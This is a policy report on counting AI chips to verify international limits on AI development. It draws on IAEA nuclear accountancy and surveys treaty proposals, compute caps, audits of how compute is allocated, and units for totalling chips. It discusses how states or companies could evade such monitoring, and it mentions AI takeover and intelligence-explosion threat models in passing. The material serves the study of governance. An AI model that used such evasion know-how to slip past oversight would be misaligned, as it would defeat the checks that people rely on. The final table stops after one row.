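# Chip inventory accounting as a basis for international AI agreements

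## What chip inventory accounting is and where it comes from

Chip inventory accounting is a proposed way to check whether states are keeping an agreement to cap or pause the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Each state would declare how many AI chips it holds and where they are, then report the chips it makes, imports, exports and scraps. Inspectors from an international body or the other party to the agreement would check those reports against production and trade records and on-site counts. The idea comes from nuclear arms control, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, has tracked uranium and plutonium in much the same way for half a century. No state has yet agreed to such accounting for chips.

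### Why count chips

An AI chip is a processor built mainly for training or running AI models, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or a Huawei Ascend. Developers create a model by training it, which means adjusting billions of internal numbers (the weights) until the model's output fits a large body of data. Training a leading model takes so many arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a single chip would need centuries to finish. Developers therefore connect thousands of chips in a data center, a building full of servers with a large power supply and cooling system, and run them in sync for weeks or months.

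Chips are expensive physical objects, whereas code and data can be copied in seconds with little trace. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that verification is practical because AI chips are expensive, specialized and used by the thousand for frontier models. It puts the 2025 price of sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia data center chip, at about $500,000. At that rate, ten thousand would cost more than $300 million, excluding the building, and purchases of that size leave invoices and freight records.

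Because AI chips are specialized, an agreement can exempt most computers. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) distinguishes data center chips from gaming cards such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, which are poorly suited to large training runs because their connections to other chips are slower.

A fabrication plant, or fab, patterns chips onto a silicon wafer, and other plants cut the wafer into dies and package them as finished chips. Efficient AI chips require manufacturing at the 14-nanometer generation or finer, which, according to Shavit, fewer than two dozen facilities in the world could do as of 2023. Inspectors with access to those facilities would know roughly how many new AI chips are made each year.

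### How nuclear material accountancy works

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the usual kind between the IAEA and a state without nuclear weapons, the state keeps the accounts and the agency verifies them. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook*, the government first creates a national accounting authority, which should be independent of anyone who operates or promotes nuclear plants. The authority divides the country's nuclear sites into "material balance areas". Each area is usually one facility, and its boundary must be drawn so that the operator can determine what material crosses it and what material is inside. The state then submits an initial report listing all the nuclear material covered by the agreement, due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force.

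From then on the operator logs every receipt, shipment and loss, and the state passes the changes on to the IAEA month by month. At agreed intervals the operator also takes a physical inventory, which means measuring what is actually there. Two lines of arithmetic close the account:

Book inventory = previous physical inventory + increases − decreases

Material unaccounted for = book inventory − current physical inventory

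The same accounting works for chips as for uranium. If a data center starts the year with 40,000 chips, receives 6,000 and sends 1,500 broken ones to be shredded, it should have 44,500 left. If the actual count is 44,380, then 120 chips are unaccounted for, though this doesn't prove theft. In the handbook, a nuclear shortfall is an estimate of what might have been available for diversion (removal to a forbidden use). The IAEA judges whether the shortfall matters by comparing it with the "significant quantity", roughly the material a state would need for one bomb.

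The IAEA's *Verification and other safeguards activities* compares on-site inspection to a bank audit. The inspector checks the plant's ledgers against the state's reports, then confirms that the material is present by counting items, weighing them, taking radiation readings or sending samples to a laboratory. Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits.

Each step has a counterpart for chips.

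| Nuclear accountancy | Chip accounting |
|---|---|
| State system of accounting | National account, the record of all AI chips for which one state answers |
| Initial report | Baseline declaration |
| Inventory change reports | Entries for production, trade and scrapping |
| Physical inventory | Count of chips in data centers and stores |
| Material unaccounted for | Unaccounted-for chips |

Nuclear accounting treats items and bulk material differently. A power reactor holds fuel assemblies, which an inspector can count. A plant that makes fuel handles powder, which someone has to weigh and sample, and every measurement has some error. Under the handbook, the expected shortfall is therefore zero at an item facility and non-zero at a bulk one. A finished AI chip is an item, but wafers being processed in a fab are closer to bulk material, because nobody knows how many working chips a wafer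 will yield until it has been tested.

A declaration is correct if what it lists is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing that belongs in it. IAEA training slides tie correctness to the assurance that nobody has diverted declared material, and completeness to the assurance that no undeclared material exists. Balancing the books mostly tests correctness, because a stock that was never recorded does not affect the balance. After the discovery of undeclared nuclear sites in some states, the IAEA set out in 1993 to check completeness too. In 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider rights.

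Checking that a state has declared all its material is still harder than checking the material it has declared. According to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency evaluated 137 states that had accepted the wider rights and concluded that all nuclear material in 75 of them had stayed in peaceful use. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material and was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared material.

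### From training logs to chip registers

Shavit's paper is mainly about how a developer could prove what its chips had been computing. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory, and inspectors would pick chips at random and compare their snapshots with the developer's records of its training runs. The paper covers chip inventories because random sampling works only if inspectors know about every chip. Otherwise, a developer could confine violations to a secret second stock, and the chips open to inspection would show no sign of them.

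Shavit proposed a "chip-owner directory". Monitors at each fab would record its output. Wafers and dies would then move under a chain of custody, with the latest holder responsible for anything that went missing. Once a finished chip reached its owner, the directory would list the chip's unique ID under that owner's name. Owners would report any chips that they resold or that broke. Shavit thought a consortium of governments would have to run the system, and recognized that it would be incomplete because buyers already held hundreds of thousands of AI chips, some of which governments might be unable to find.

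*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), written alongside Shavit's study, works out the accounts in an appendix. Under Baker's hypothetical treaty, each state ensures that its cutting-edge AI chips have certain design features, including a unique identifier. It tells an international organization where the chips and the machines that make them are, and keeps this information current. It may keep data center chips only at production sites, data centers, stores and scrapping plants or, for a limited time, in transit between them.

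The inspectorate must then verify that not many AI chips are in use at undeclared locations, and that not many of the chips at declared locations lack the required features, whether from the start or because of tampering. Baker wants a system that catches very large hidden or altered stocks, and accepts that it will miss small ones.

For the first goal, Baker lists the ways chips could reach a secret site. A fab could under-report its output or house undeclared machines. A state could build a secret fab. Chips could disappear from a data center, from a truck, or from a scrapping plant that falsely reports having melted them. Baker gives at least two ways to detect each of these. A fab that under-reports, for example, would have to evade the instruments on its production machines, hide its purchases of materials and get the surplus chips past a monitored gate. Baker counts at least two more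 ways to find chips that get out anyway, such as satellite images and "challenge" inspections of suspect buildings. Interviews and tips from human sources add another, making at least five layers of defense against hidden stocks. Baker finds only three layers against tampering at declared sites: inspection of sampled chips, video surveillance and human sources.

Baker tentatively considers this system highly reliable, but presents it as an illustration, not a policy suggestion. The number of layers may overstate its reliability, because several could fail for the same reason. If each of five layers had an even chance of missing a hidden stock, and the misses were independent, all five would fail together about 3 times in 100. But a government that runs the customs posts, guards the buildings and can frighten the staff may defeat several layers with one effort, which could raise the odds of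 escape back toward one in two. Monitoring factories and shipments also gives no assurance about chips sold before the monitoring began, so only the search for hidden sites helps with those.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) groups ten methods by whose consent they need. Five need none from the suspected state: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers require access. Automatic location tracking and automatic reports of forbidden use require agreed rules on hardware. Customs data come closest to a ledger of the chip trade, and a surge of imports far beyond what a region's declared data centers need would stand out. The paper suggests that a state could avoid such a surge by making its own chips or using older ones.

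*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out four subgoals. One is to ensure that there are no hidden data centers or large, scattered collections of chips. The other three concern what known chips compute and whether the resulting models follow the rules. The paper replaces the earlier five layers with a new list of six: security features on the chip, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews, and national intelligence. The last three could start fairly soon, but much of the equipment for the first three either does not exist yet or has not been thoroughly tested against attack.

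By November 2025, the inventory had become the basis for an entire proposed treaty. Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and supervises those between 10^22 and 10^24. (DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released that January, took about 4 × 10^24.) The coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of 16 H100s) outside monitored facilities. Parties would have to declare any larger cluster. An accurate count matters far more here than in Shavit's scheme, because a party that could hide a few thousand chips could use them to break the training ban.

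In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for AI counterparts to 24 IAEA tools. The counterpart to the physical inventory is a "Hardware Inventory Report", which companies would file confidentially. It would cover AI chips as well as processors, memory, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec finds the concept sound but its near-term feasibility low, because no central body has the power to demand the report.

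### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Nuclear safeguards have a better record than their reputation suggests, at least at sites that states had declared. Baker found no case of a state even attempting to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. The absence of reported attempts doesn't prove there were none, but it covers decades.

Chips are in one respect easier to account for than plutonium. A packaged chip is a discrete object that can carry a serial number, so an inspector can ask for a particular chip and see whether the operator produces it. The operator can't explain a missing chip as measurement error. The method requires serial numbers that nobody can forge, so Shavit wants chip designers to make the burned-in ID unalterable. Baker adds that advanced chips come from a highly concentrated supply chain, whereas uranium sources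 and nuclear facilities are relatively scattered.

AI chips are harder to detect from a distance than uranium enrichment. Centrifuges that enrich uranium scatter distinctive particles, and Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. Wasil and colleagues hope to detect running data centers from outside by their power draw and heat, but data centers used for other purposes, such as streaming films, produce the same signs. An operator could also build underground, pump the heat into a lake or put the site inside a power plant. These methods would not detect chips in storage, which draw no power and give off no heat.

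An error in the baseline declaration of chips would matter less over time, unlike an error in a nuclear declaration. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a kilogram that went missing in 1975 could still be used in a bomb, while a chip falls behind its successors within a few years. Shavit expected lost older chips to matter less and less for this reason, and Baker suggests that a waiting period before scrapping could make diverted chips obsolete by the time anyone got hold of them. However, Scher and colleagues point out that better algorithms and data keep raising what a developer can achieve with a fixed amount of computation, so old chips do not become harmless.

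Private firms hold the chips, which have grown in number from hundreds of thousands in 2023 to millions. IAEA safeguards already cover many commercial nuclear companies, so private ownership has a precedent. Baker compared the IAEA's roughly 2,900 field inspections a year with estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centers worldwide, and judged that direct inspection would cost less than in the nuclear case or about the same. Baker warns that these calculations are very rough, and they predate most of the current building boom.

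In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari drew on data from 33 arms control treaties and found the comparison with AI weak on other grounds. The same cluster of GPUs can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge capabilities as well as look for a substance. Inspectors at the international agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI also changes every 6 to 24 months, while the chemical weapons protocols of 1997 still largely hold. Simply counting chips avoids some of these problems, because inspectors can check that a chip is in its rack without judging what it is for, and few of them need to be machine learning experts. The list of chips to count would still need constant revision.

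A more awkward difference is that neither the United States nor China, whose chips matter most, has had to give inspectors a complete national account of its nuclear material. Comprehensive safeguards bind states without nuclear weapons. The United States and China are among the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, which have only "voluntary offer" agreements, under which the IAEA selects facilities from a list the state draws up.

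The missile treaties between Washington and Moscow are a better precedent for rivals who inspect each other. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. As in chip accounting, the inspectors were counting discrete objects. But China was not a party to the treaty, which eliminated about 2,600 missiles, while a chip agreement would have to cover millions of chips.

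### Where matters stand in December 2026

No state has made a baseline declaration of its AI chips, no agreement requires one, and no international body exists to receive one. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty is missing.

New proposals continue to appear. In October, josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, collected the unilateral and bilateral methods for general readers and cited a new poll in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. In November, Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argued that governments can constrain frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

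The more immediate motive for work on tracking chips is smuggling. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University, assesses technical ways to verify where chips are, because large-scale smuggling undermines American export controls. Smuggling would also make a national chip inventory inaccurate if it were compiled from trade records alone, because those records would list a smuggled chip under the wrong country or omit it.

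In November 2026, officials from ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration. According to Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, the declaration seeks to strengthen efforts against the unauthorized transfer or misuse of AI technology. This is a different task from counting the chips each country holds. The signatories are the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. China did not sign.

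## Choosing what to limit: chips held or chips used

Counting chips restricts no one unless an agreement also sets a limit. Proposals include five kinds of limits: on the chips a state owns, the chips it makes each year, the size of any connected group of chips, the computation in a single training run, and the share of computing time that developers spend on AI research. Inspectors can check limits on ownership and production mainly by counting chips, because these limits apply however the chips are used, but counting cannot show whether developers are complying with limits on training and research.

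### Limits on stock and production

A cap on a state's total stock of chips is the simplest limit to check. Inspectors count the chips, convert them to a common unit and compare the total with the cap, without needing to see code or customer data. But the total doesn't show what the chips are used for. A state could stay under the cap and put every chip into one enormous training run, or exceed it while running only translation and medical software. A cap could rule out dangerous training by itself only if it were so low that the whole permitted stock could not carry out such training, and a cap that low would also stop many ordinary AI services.

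Setting the ceiling is also politically awkward because the parties hold very different numbers of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and attributes 1.12 million of them to China. That is 5.5 percent, but China's share may be higher because another 3.4 million chips belong to small or unidentified owners. Beijing would have little reason to accept a freeze at present holdings, which would lock in the gap. An equal ceiling near the Chinese level would force American companies to give up most of their chips. States have accepted comparable sacrifices before, as Scher and colleagues note of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships.

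The main argument for a very low stock is that it gives other countries time to respond if one abandons the agreement. A country with a working fleet of chips can start forbidden training the day it leaves. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world decommissioned its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, and others could intervene long before it finished. They still don't recommend this, because they think monitoring can work and the chips are too useful to give up.

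A production cap has a similar but slower effect. The MIRI draft makes it optional. The council that governs the agreement, at first the United States and China, could limit annual output to replacements for aging chips plus a modest expansion. The accounts would have to cover every plant able to make AI chips, along with the suppliers of essential parts. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. They think governments could halt production if they had to. Scher and colleagues treat a halt as the fallback if tracking and anti-smuggling measures fail, and note that inspectors would still have to monitor the plants to confirm that they were making only other kinds of chip.

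A cap on production does not limit the chips already sold. New chips will soon outnumber them, but Scher and colleagues argue that the older chips still matter because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world total.

### Limits on clusters and training runs

Frontier training needs many chips working together, so an agreement can limit the size of chip clusters rather than national totals. The MIRI draft does this by limiting clusters outside monitored facilities to 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines exceed 25 gigabits per second (faster than internet connections outside data centers), or if they work on a job together. A separate limit of 1,280 gigabytes on a cluster's total memory is meant to hinder training spread across many small sites. Checking such a rule requires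 more than a list of serial numbers, so the register that parties would file within 120 days, and update at least every 90, has to show where the chips are and how they are connected.

Smaller groups of chips stay off the register, so the accounts cannot show whether someone is quietly accumulating them. The draft requires only "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales. A cheating state could also scatter its chips across sites just under the limit and link them over the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that inspecting one site may turn up evidence leading to the rest, even if the operators disguise their traffic, and that such an operation would be very unlikely to stay secret. However, MIRI is judging a weak point of its own treaty, and inspectors would have to find the first site before they could trace the others from it.

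Most complete plans limit both cluster size and the total computation in a training run. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which give numerical thresholds. Three of those four have two tiers, with oversight above the lower threshold and a ban above the upper one: the MIRI draft, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025).

| Plan | Training run: oversight above | Training run: ban above | Cluster speed: oversight above | Cluster speed: ban above |
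|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents (about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s) | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^20 FLOP/s |

Oversight means monitoring in the MIRI draft and a license in the other two plans. The fourth proposal bans training above 10^25 FLOP and has no lower tier. The thresholds for a ban differ by a factor of up to a thousand. Nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and Scher and colleagues set their threshold slightly below the leading models of August 2025 to leave a margin for better algorithms. They add a tighter ban, at 10^23 FLOP, on further training of models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP. Developers have published the weights of many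 of them, so governments can no longer stop people from using those models, but they can still prevent large modifications.

Speed limits reinforce training limits, because a slow enough cluster cannot reach the training compute limit in any useful time. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A cluster at Miotti's upper speed limit, running at full capacity, would need about three years to reach 10^27. At Aguirre's upper limit it would take less than four months, so his plan depends much more on monitoring the training itself.

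A chip inventory cannot show whether a party has kept to a training limit, because a chip used for a forbidden training run looks the same as one used to serve customers. Inspectors need records of how chips were used and an agreed way to count compute. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that technical ambiguities in the counting create loopholes in laws that rely on compute thresholds. The MIRI draft closes one such loophole by counting the raw number of operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

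Developers might also split a large job into pieces that each fall below the threshold. Seferis and Fist think cloud providers could detect this from what they can already observe about their customers' workloads (*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*). This would help somewhat with domestic regulation, but less when the cheater is a state that controls the provider.

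Training limits also weaken with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now could achieve as much as one of nearly 3 × 10^25 FLOP today. Their draft therefore also restricts research on better algorithms, but chip accounts are of little help in enforcing that restriction. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports a finding that around half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. That is half the draft's cluster limit, and the computation involved, about 10^21 FLOP, is a tenth of its monitoring threshold. Chip accounts could still help catch tests of which ideas work at scale, because those tests need bigger clusters. To catch the rest of the research, Scher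 lists 28 other mechanisms, including whistleblower rewards, resident auditors and automated code review.

A limit on training comes too late for a dangerous model that already exists. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that governance would then have to focus on inference (running a trained model). The MIRI draft relies on a judgment from August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence through inference. That judgment already looks dated, because Scher now expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement enters into force.

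### Why limits on use still need a full count

A use limit lets data centers keep serving customers, but their owners have to accept continuous monitoring. The MIRI draft lists methods that include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared jobs to check the declared results. Inspectors could also make some misuse physically difficult. With the methods of 2025, training required much faster links between chips than inference did, so low-bandwidth cables would in effect limit a data center to inference. Inspectors would then have to make sure that nobody swapped the cables for faster ones.

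Sources disagree about how much of this would work today. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute and its allocation among the things inspectors could verify now or in the near future. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, surveys the field and concludes that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, August 2026) describes a small group of engineers still working on them. One design, in MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, would record traffic with taps on the network cables and evaluate the recordings on computers with no outside connection, so that neither side has to trust the other's chips. The view that the tools are not ready seems right for an agreement between rivals,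 since a tool that can measure an honest operator's workload may still fail when a government tries to deceive inspectors.

Even perfect monitoring covers only the chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. The proposals they reviewed concentrate on the first task. They warn that if the search for hidden chips fails, inspectors will see only what each party chooses to show them.

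Chips would still need to be counted even if they had built-in security features. These features could in principle report a chip's activity from anywhere, but Scher and colleagues object that an owner could decline to update the firmware on chips that nobody else can find. A cap on chips held and a cap on chip use therefore need the same inventory, and the cap on use also needs a second layer of checks.

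### Compute allocation disclosures

The most detailed recent proposal for limiting use comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls for frontier AI companies to report regularly how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and customers, and for outside auditors to check the reports. Lifland argues that any limit short of switching the chips off requires auditors to verify both the stated allocation and the absence of hidden compute.

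A limit on the research share would also avoid a problem with delaying training runs alone. Researchers would keep finding better algorithms during the delay, creating what Lifland calls a "software overhang". The accumulated improvements could cause a sudden jump in capability once training resumed, and rivals could steal them before then.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a procedure for measuring how a company uses its chips. The company logs each job's GPU-hours, chip type, time, and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log also includes the code and datasets. For inference, it includes the model, the amount of text processed, whether the output feeds into training, and a transcript unless the company has promised the customer not to keep one. Staff and AI classifiers then sort the jobs by whether they advance capabilities,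 convert the hours into H100-equivalents, and estimate how much capacity was idle.

The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and a third-party auditor verifies them. The report also gives the estimated error, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company classified as non-capabilities work. In the worked example, capabilities research falls from 66 percent of compute before any slowdown to 20 percent after it, while the share used to serve customers rises to 51 percent.

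The chip inventory determines how many chip-hours the log must account for. A company with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks. If its logged jobs and idle time add up to only 30 million, the auditor can ask about the missing 3.6 million. But if the company has another 20,000 chips that the auditor doesn't know about, the log can match the inventory and still omit everything run on those chips.

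In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the year to put a more durable regime in place. They say they are not very confident in any one detail.

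Dean and Larsen concede that the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown that companies have strong reasons to evade. They argue that stronger auditing could keep the error at about 6 percent even under heavy pressure to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company that reports using 15 percent for capabilities research, the most the cap allows, could be using 21 percent, which is two-fifths more than the cap.

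Executives might lie, or staff might conspire without their knowledge. Dean and Larsen worry more that a company could, without an outright lie, label capabilities research as something else or move it onto another company's chips. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, consider the boundaries of capabilities work too fuzzy for a perfect measure. They note that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would be simple and hard to game but would leave no incentive to shift compute toward safety. Their own definition exempts some activities and, in doubtful cases, errs toward counting too much.

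An earlier plan, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), avoids part of this problem. It suggests minimum shares of compute instead of a cap, for example 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research. Companies would have to publish the results of the safety work and most of its code. Auditors would not need to judge whether a project was really about safety, because a company that used the safety compute to improve capabilities would be sharing the benefit with its competitors.

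Fixed percentages also have weaknesses. According to the AI Futures Project, most of the delay they produce comes while AI systems are still relatively weak, when delay is least valuable. A percentage cap also lets research compute grow with the total stock of chips, since 15 percent of a doubled fleet is as much as 30 percent of the old one. It therefore won't hold research compute down unless something else limits the stock. Finally, the scheme would first apply to companies under a government that wants the rules to work. The AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors would be enough in that case, but a state determined to cheat could tamper with its own data centers and supply chain, so an international version would need hardware-based checks such as network taps.

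### Switching chips off under supervision

If inspectors cannot verify how chips are used, the parties can leave the chips in place, switch them off and check that they stay off, instead of destroying them or trusting their owners. The MIRI draft requires this wherever inspectors cannot be sufficiently sure that chips are in permitted use.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes two ways to cut power to AI chips. An operator can disconnect a whole data center from its main and backup power. Outsiders could probably verify this from the site's power draw and their knowledge of its generators, perhaps with thermal imaging as well. But disconnecting the whole site also stops any unrelated computing there, such as a hospital's records system. Alternatively, the operator can unplug only the AI chips. Inspectors could verify this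 with cameras or visits, or from outside the building if the chips' power or cooling needs differ enough from those of the other machines.

Seals would help keep the count valid between visits. The IAEA relies on more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras at nuclear facilities, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues. A sealed rack of unpowered chips would be about the easiest entry in a national account to check, because the same serial numbers should be there every time. Koopmanschap and Barten regard complete shutdown as reliable even where every other check leaves doubt, since the operator can cut power to an entire facility from a single point.

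The drawback of sealing chips is that they earn nothing while newer designs overtake them, and customers lose the services that ran on them. The AI Futures Project expects that if countries agreed to a pause without preparation, each might have to shut down the large majority of its GPUs for a time. David (in Somerville) likewise thinks a training pause agreed today would probably mean closing data centers, and that verification tools would let them reopen. An agreement could therefore start with most large clusters under seal and release them one by one as inspectors became able to monitor their use.

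Sealed chips also remain ready for use, so sealing them does little to lengthen a breakout. The AI Futures Project uses the term "dry tinder" for compute that an agreement keeps away from capabilities work, and fears very rapid AI progress if the agreement collapses and everyone turns that compute to capabilities work at once. In its scenario *AI 2040*, the parties respond to this risk by deliberately entering a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the other's computing capacity. Scher and colleagues want chips gathered in a limited number of declared sites partly so that, if a party did break out, the others would know where its chips were and could disable them more easily.

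## Choosing a unit for adding up different chips

A cap on a country's chips needs a unit, and the number of chips would be a misleading one. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which builds TPUs for Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65 percent more than in the previous quarter. The computing power of those shipments grew faster, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the mix shifted toward more powerful chips. An agreement that limited only the number of chips would have missed part of that growth. It would also have given each party a reason to replace every old chip with the most powerful one it could get.

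Even the number of chips depends on whether one counts dies or packages. Each of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs contains two dies in one package. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but Epoch AI takes this to mean 6 million dies, or 3 million chips. A national account could avoid this ambiguity by counting packages, listing them by model, and converting each model's count into a common unit.

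### The candidate units

The conversion works the same way whatever the unit. A model's conversion ratio is its rating divided by the rating of a reference chip, here the H100:

Fleet total = sum over all models of (number of chips × chip's rating ÷ H100's rating)

The simplest rating is the peak number of operations per second at a fixed precision. Chips can store numbers in 16, 8 or 4 bits, and shorter numbers are less exact but faster to process. *Hardware Assumptions and Units* gives the H100 about 989 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s) in the 16-bit format FP16 and 1,979 trillion in the 8-bit format FP8.

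Total processing performance (TPP), the measure in US export rules, tries to make the choice of format irrelevant:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, and the formula includes a factor of 2 because each step contains two operations. For the H100 in FP16, this gives 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. The result is nearly the same in FP8 because halving the bit length usually doubles the speed.

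Two other ratings describe memory. Capacity, in gigabytes, limits how large a model a chip can hold. Bandwidth, in terabytes per second, is how fast the chip can read that memory. To total either one, inspectors would replace the operation rate in the fleet formula with that rating.

A combined index mixes several ratings. One simple version is a weighted geometric mean:

Index = (operation rate ÷ H100's)^w × (memory bandwidth ÷ H100's)^(1 − w)

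Negotiators would have to agree on the weight w, which runs from 0 to 1. The choice matters a good deal. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that adds memory and communication between chips to the operation rate. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold by that index, while 8-bit computing power rose only 2.6-fold.

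### Two definitions of the H100-equivalent

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines one H100-equivalent as 989 TFLOP/s in FP16, or a TPP of 15,824. They based the unit on operation rate because they consider it more important for training than any other chip rating, including memory. With this unit, they also don't need to draw a sharp line between AI chips and other advanced chips. A group of chips needs monitoring if it could train or run AI models and its total exceeds the limit, whatever the manufacturer calls the chips.

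Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the same name for a different quantity. It divides a chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by the H100's. The dense rate excludes the speedup some chips get from skipping zeros. Epoch AI prefers 8-bit formats because it understands that major developers now use them widely for both training and inference. It also says the choice of format rarely changes the ratios much.

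For some chips, the count depends on the number format used. Amazon rates its Trainium3 chip at about 671 TFLOP/s in 16-bit formats and 2,517 in 8-bit ones, which makes it equal to 0.68 of an H100 by the first rate and 1.27 by the second. A million of them could therefore count as 680,000 H100-equivalents or as 1.27 million. The MIRI definition allows both figures, because the chip's TPP is based on its 8-bit rate. The draft resolves this for clusters by adding up TPP, and a cap on national stocks would need the same rule.

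The draft's memory test for clusters is set at 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s. It matters most for chips such as Nvidia's H20, a model weakened for the Chinese market that has more memory than the H100 but about 15 percent of its operation rate. If clusters were measured by operation rate alone, an owner could put 106 H20s together before the cluster needed monitoring. Under the memory test, a cluster needs monitoring once it has 14. No memory test applies to national totals.

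### A worked example

This example uses two hypothetical countries that together hold five kinds of chip. The first table gives the makers' peak ratings for dense arithmetic, rounded. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 9,000 TFLOP/s for the B200 in 4-bit arithmetic, and the chip's 8-bit and 16-bit rates in the table are a half and a quarter of that. The Ascend ratings come from a 2025 paper by Huawei's engineers on the company's CloudMatrix 384 system.

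| Chip | 16-bit TFLOP/s | 8-bit TFLOP/s | Memory, GB | Bandwidth, TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 296 | 96 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 180 | 8.0 |
| Google TPUv7 | 2,307 | 4,614 | 192 | 7.4 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 | 1,504 | 128 | 3.2 |

Country A has 10,000 H100s, 5,000 B200s and 5,000 TPUv7s. Country B has 25,000 H20s and 10,000 Ascend 910Cs. The second table gives each country's total in H100 equivalents, to the nearest thousand.

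| | Chips | By 16-bit rate | By 8-bit rate | By bandwidth | By memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 20,000 | 33,000 | 33,000 | 33,000 | 33,000 |
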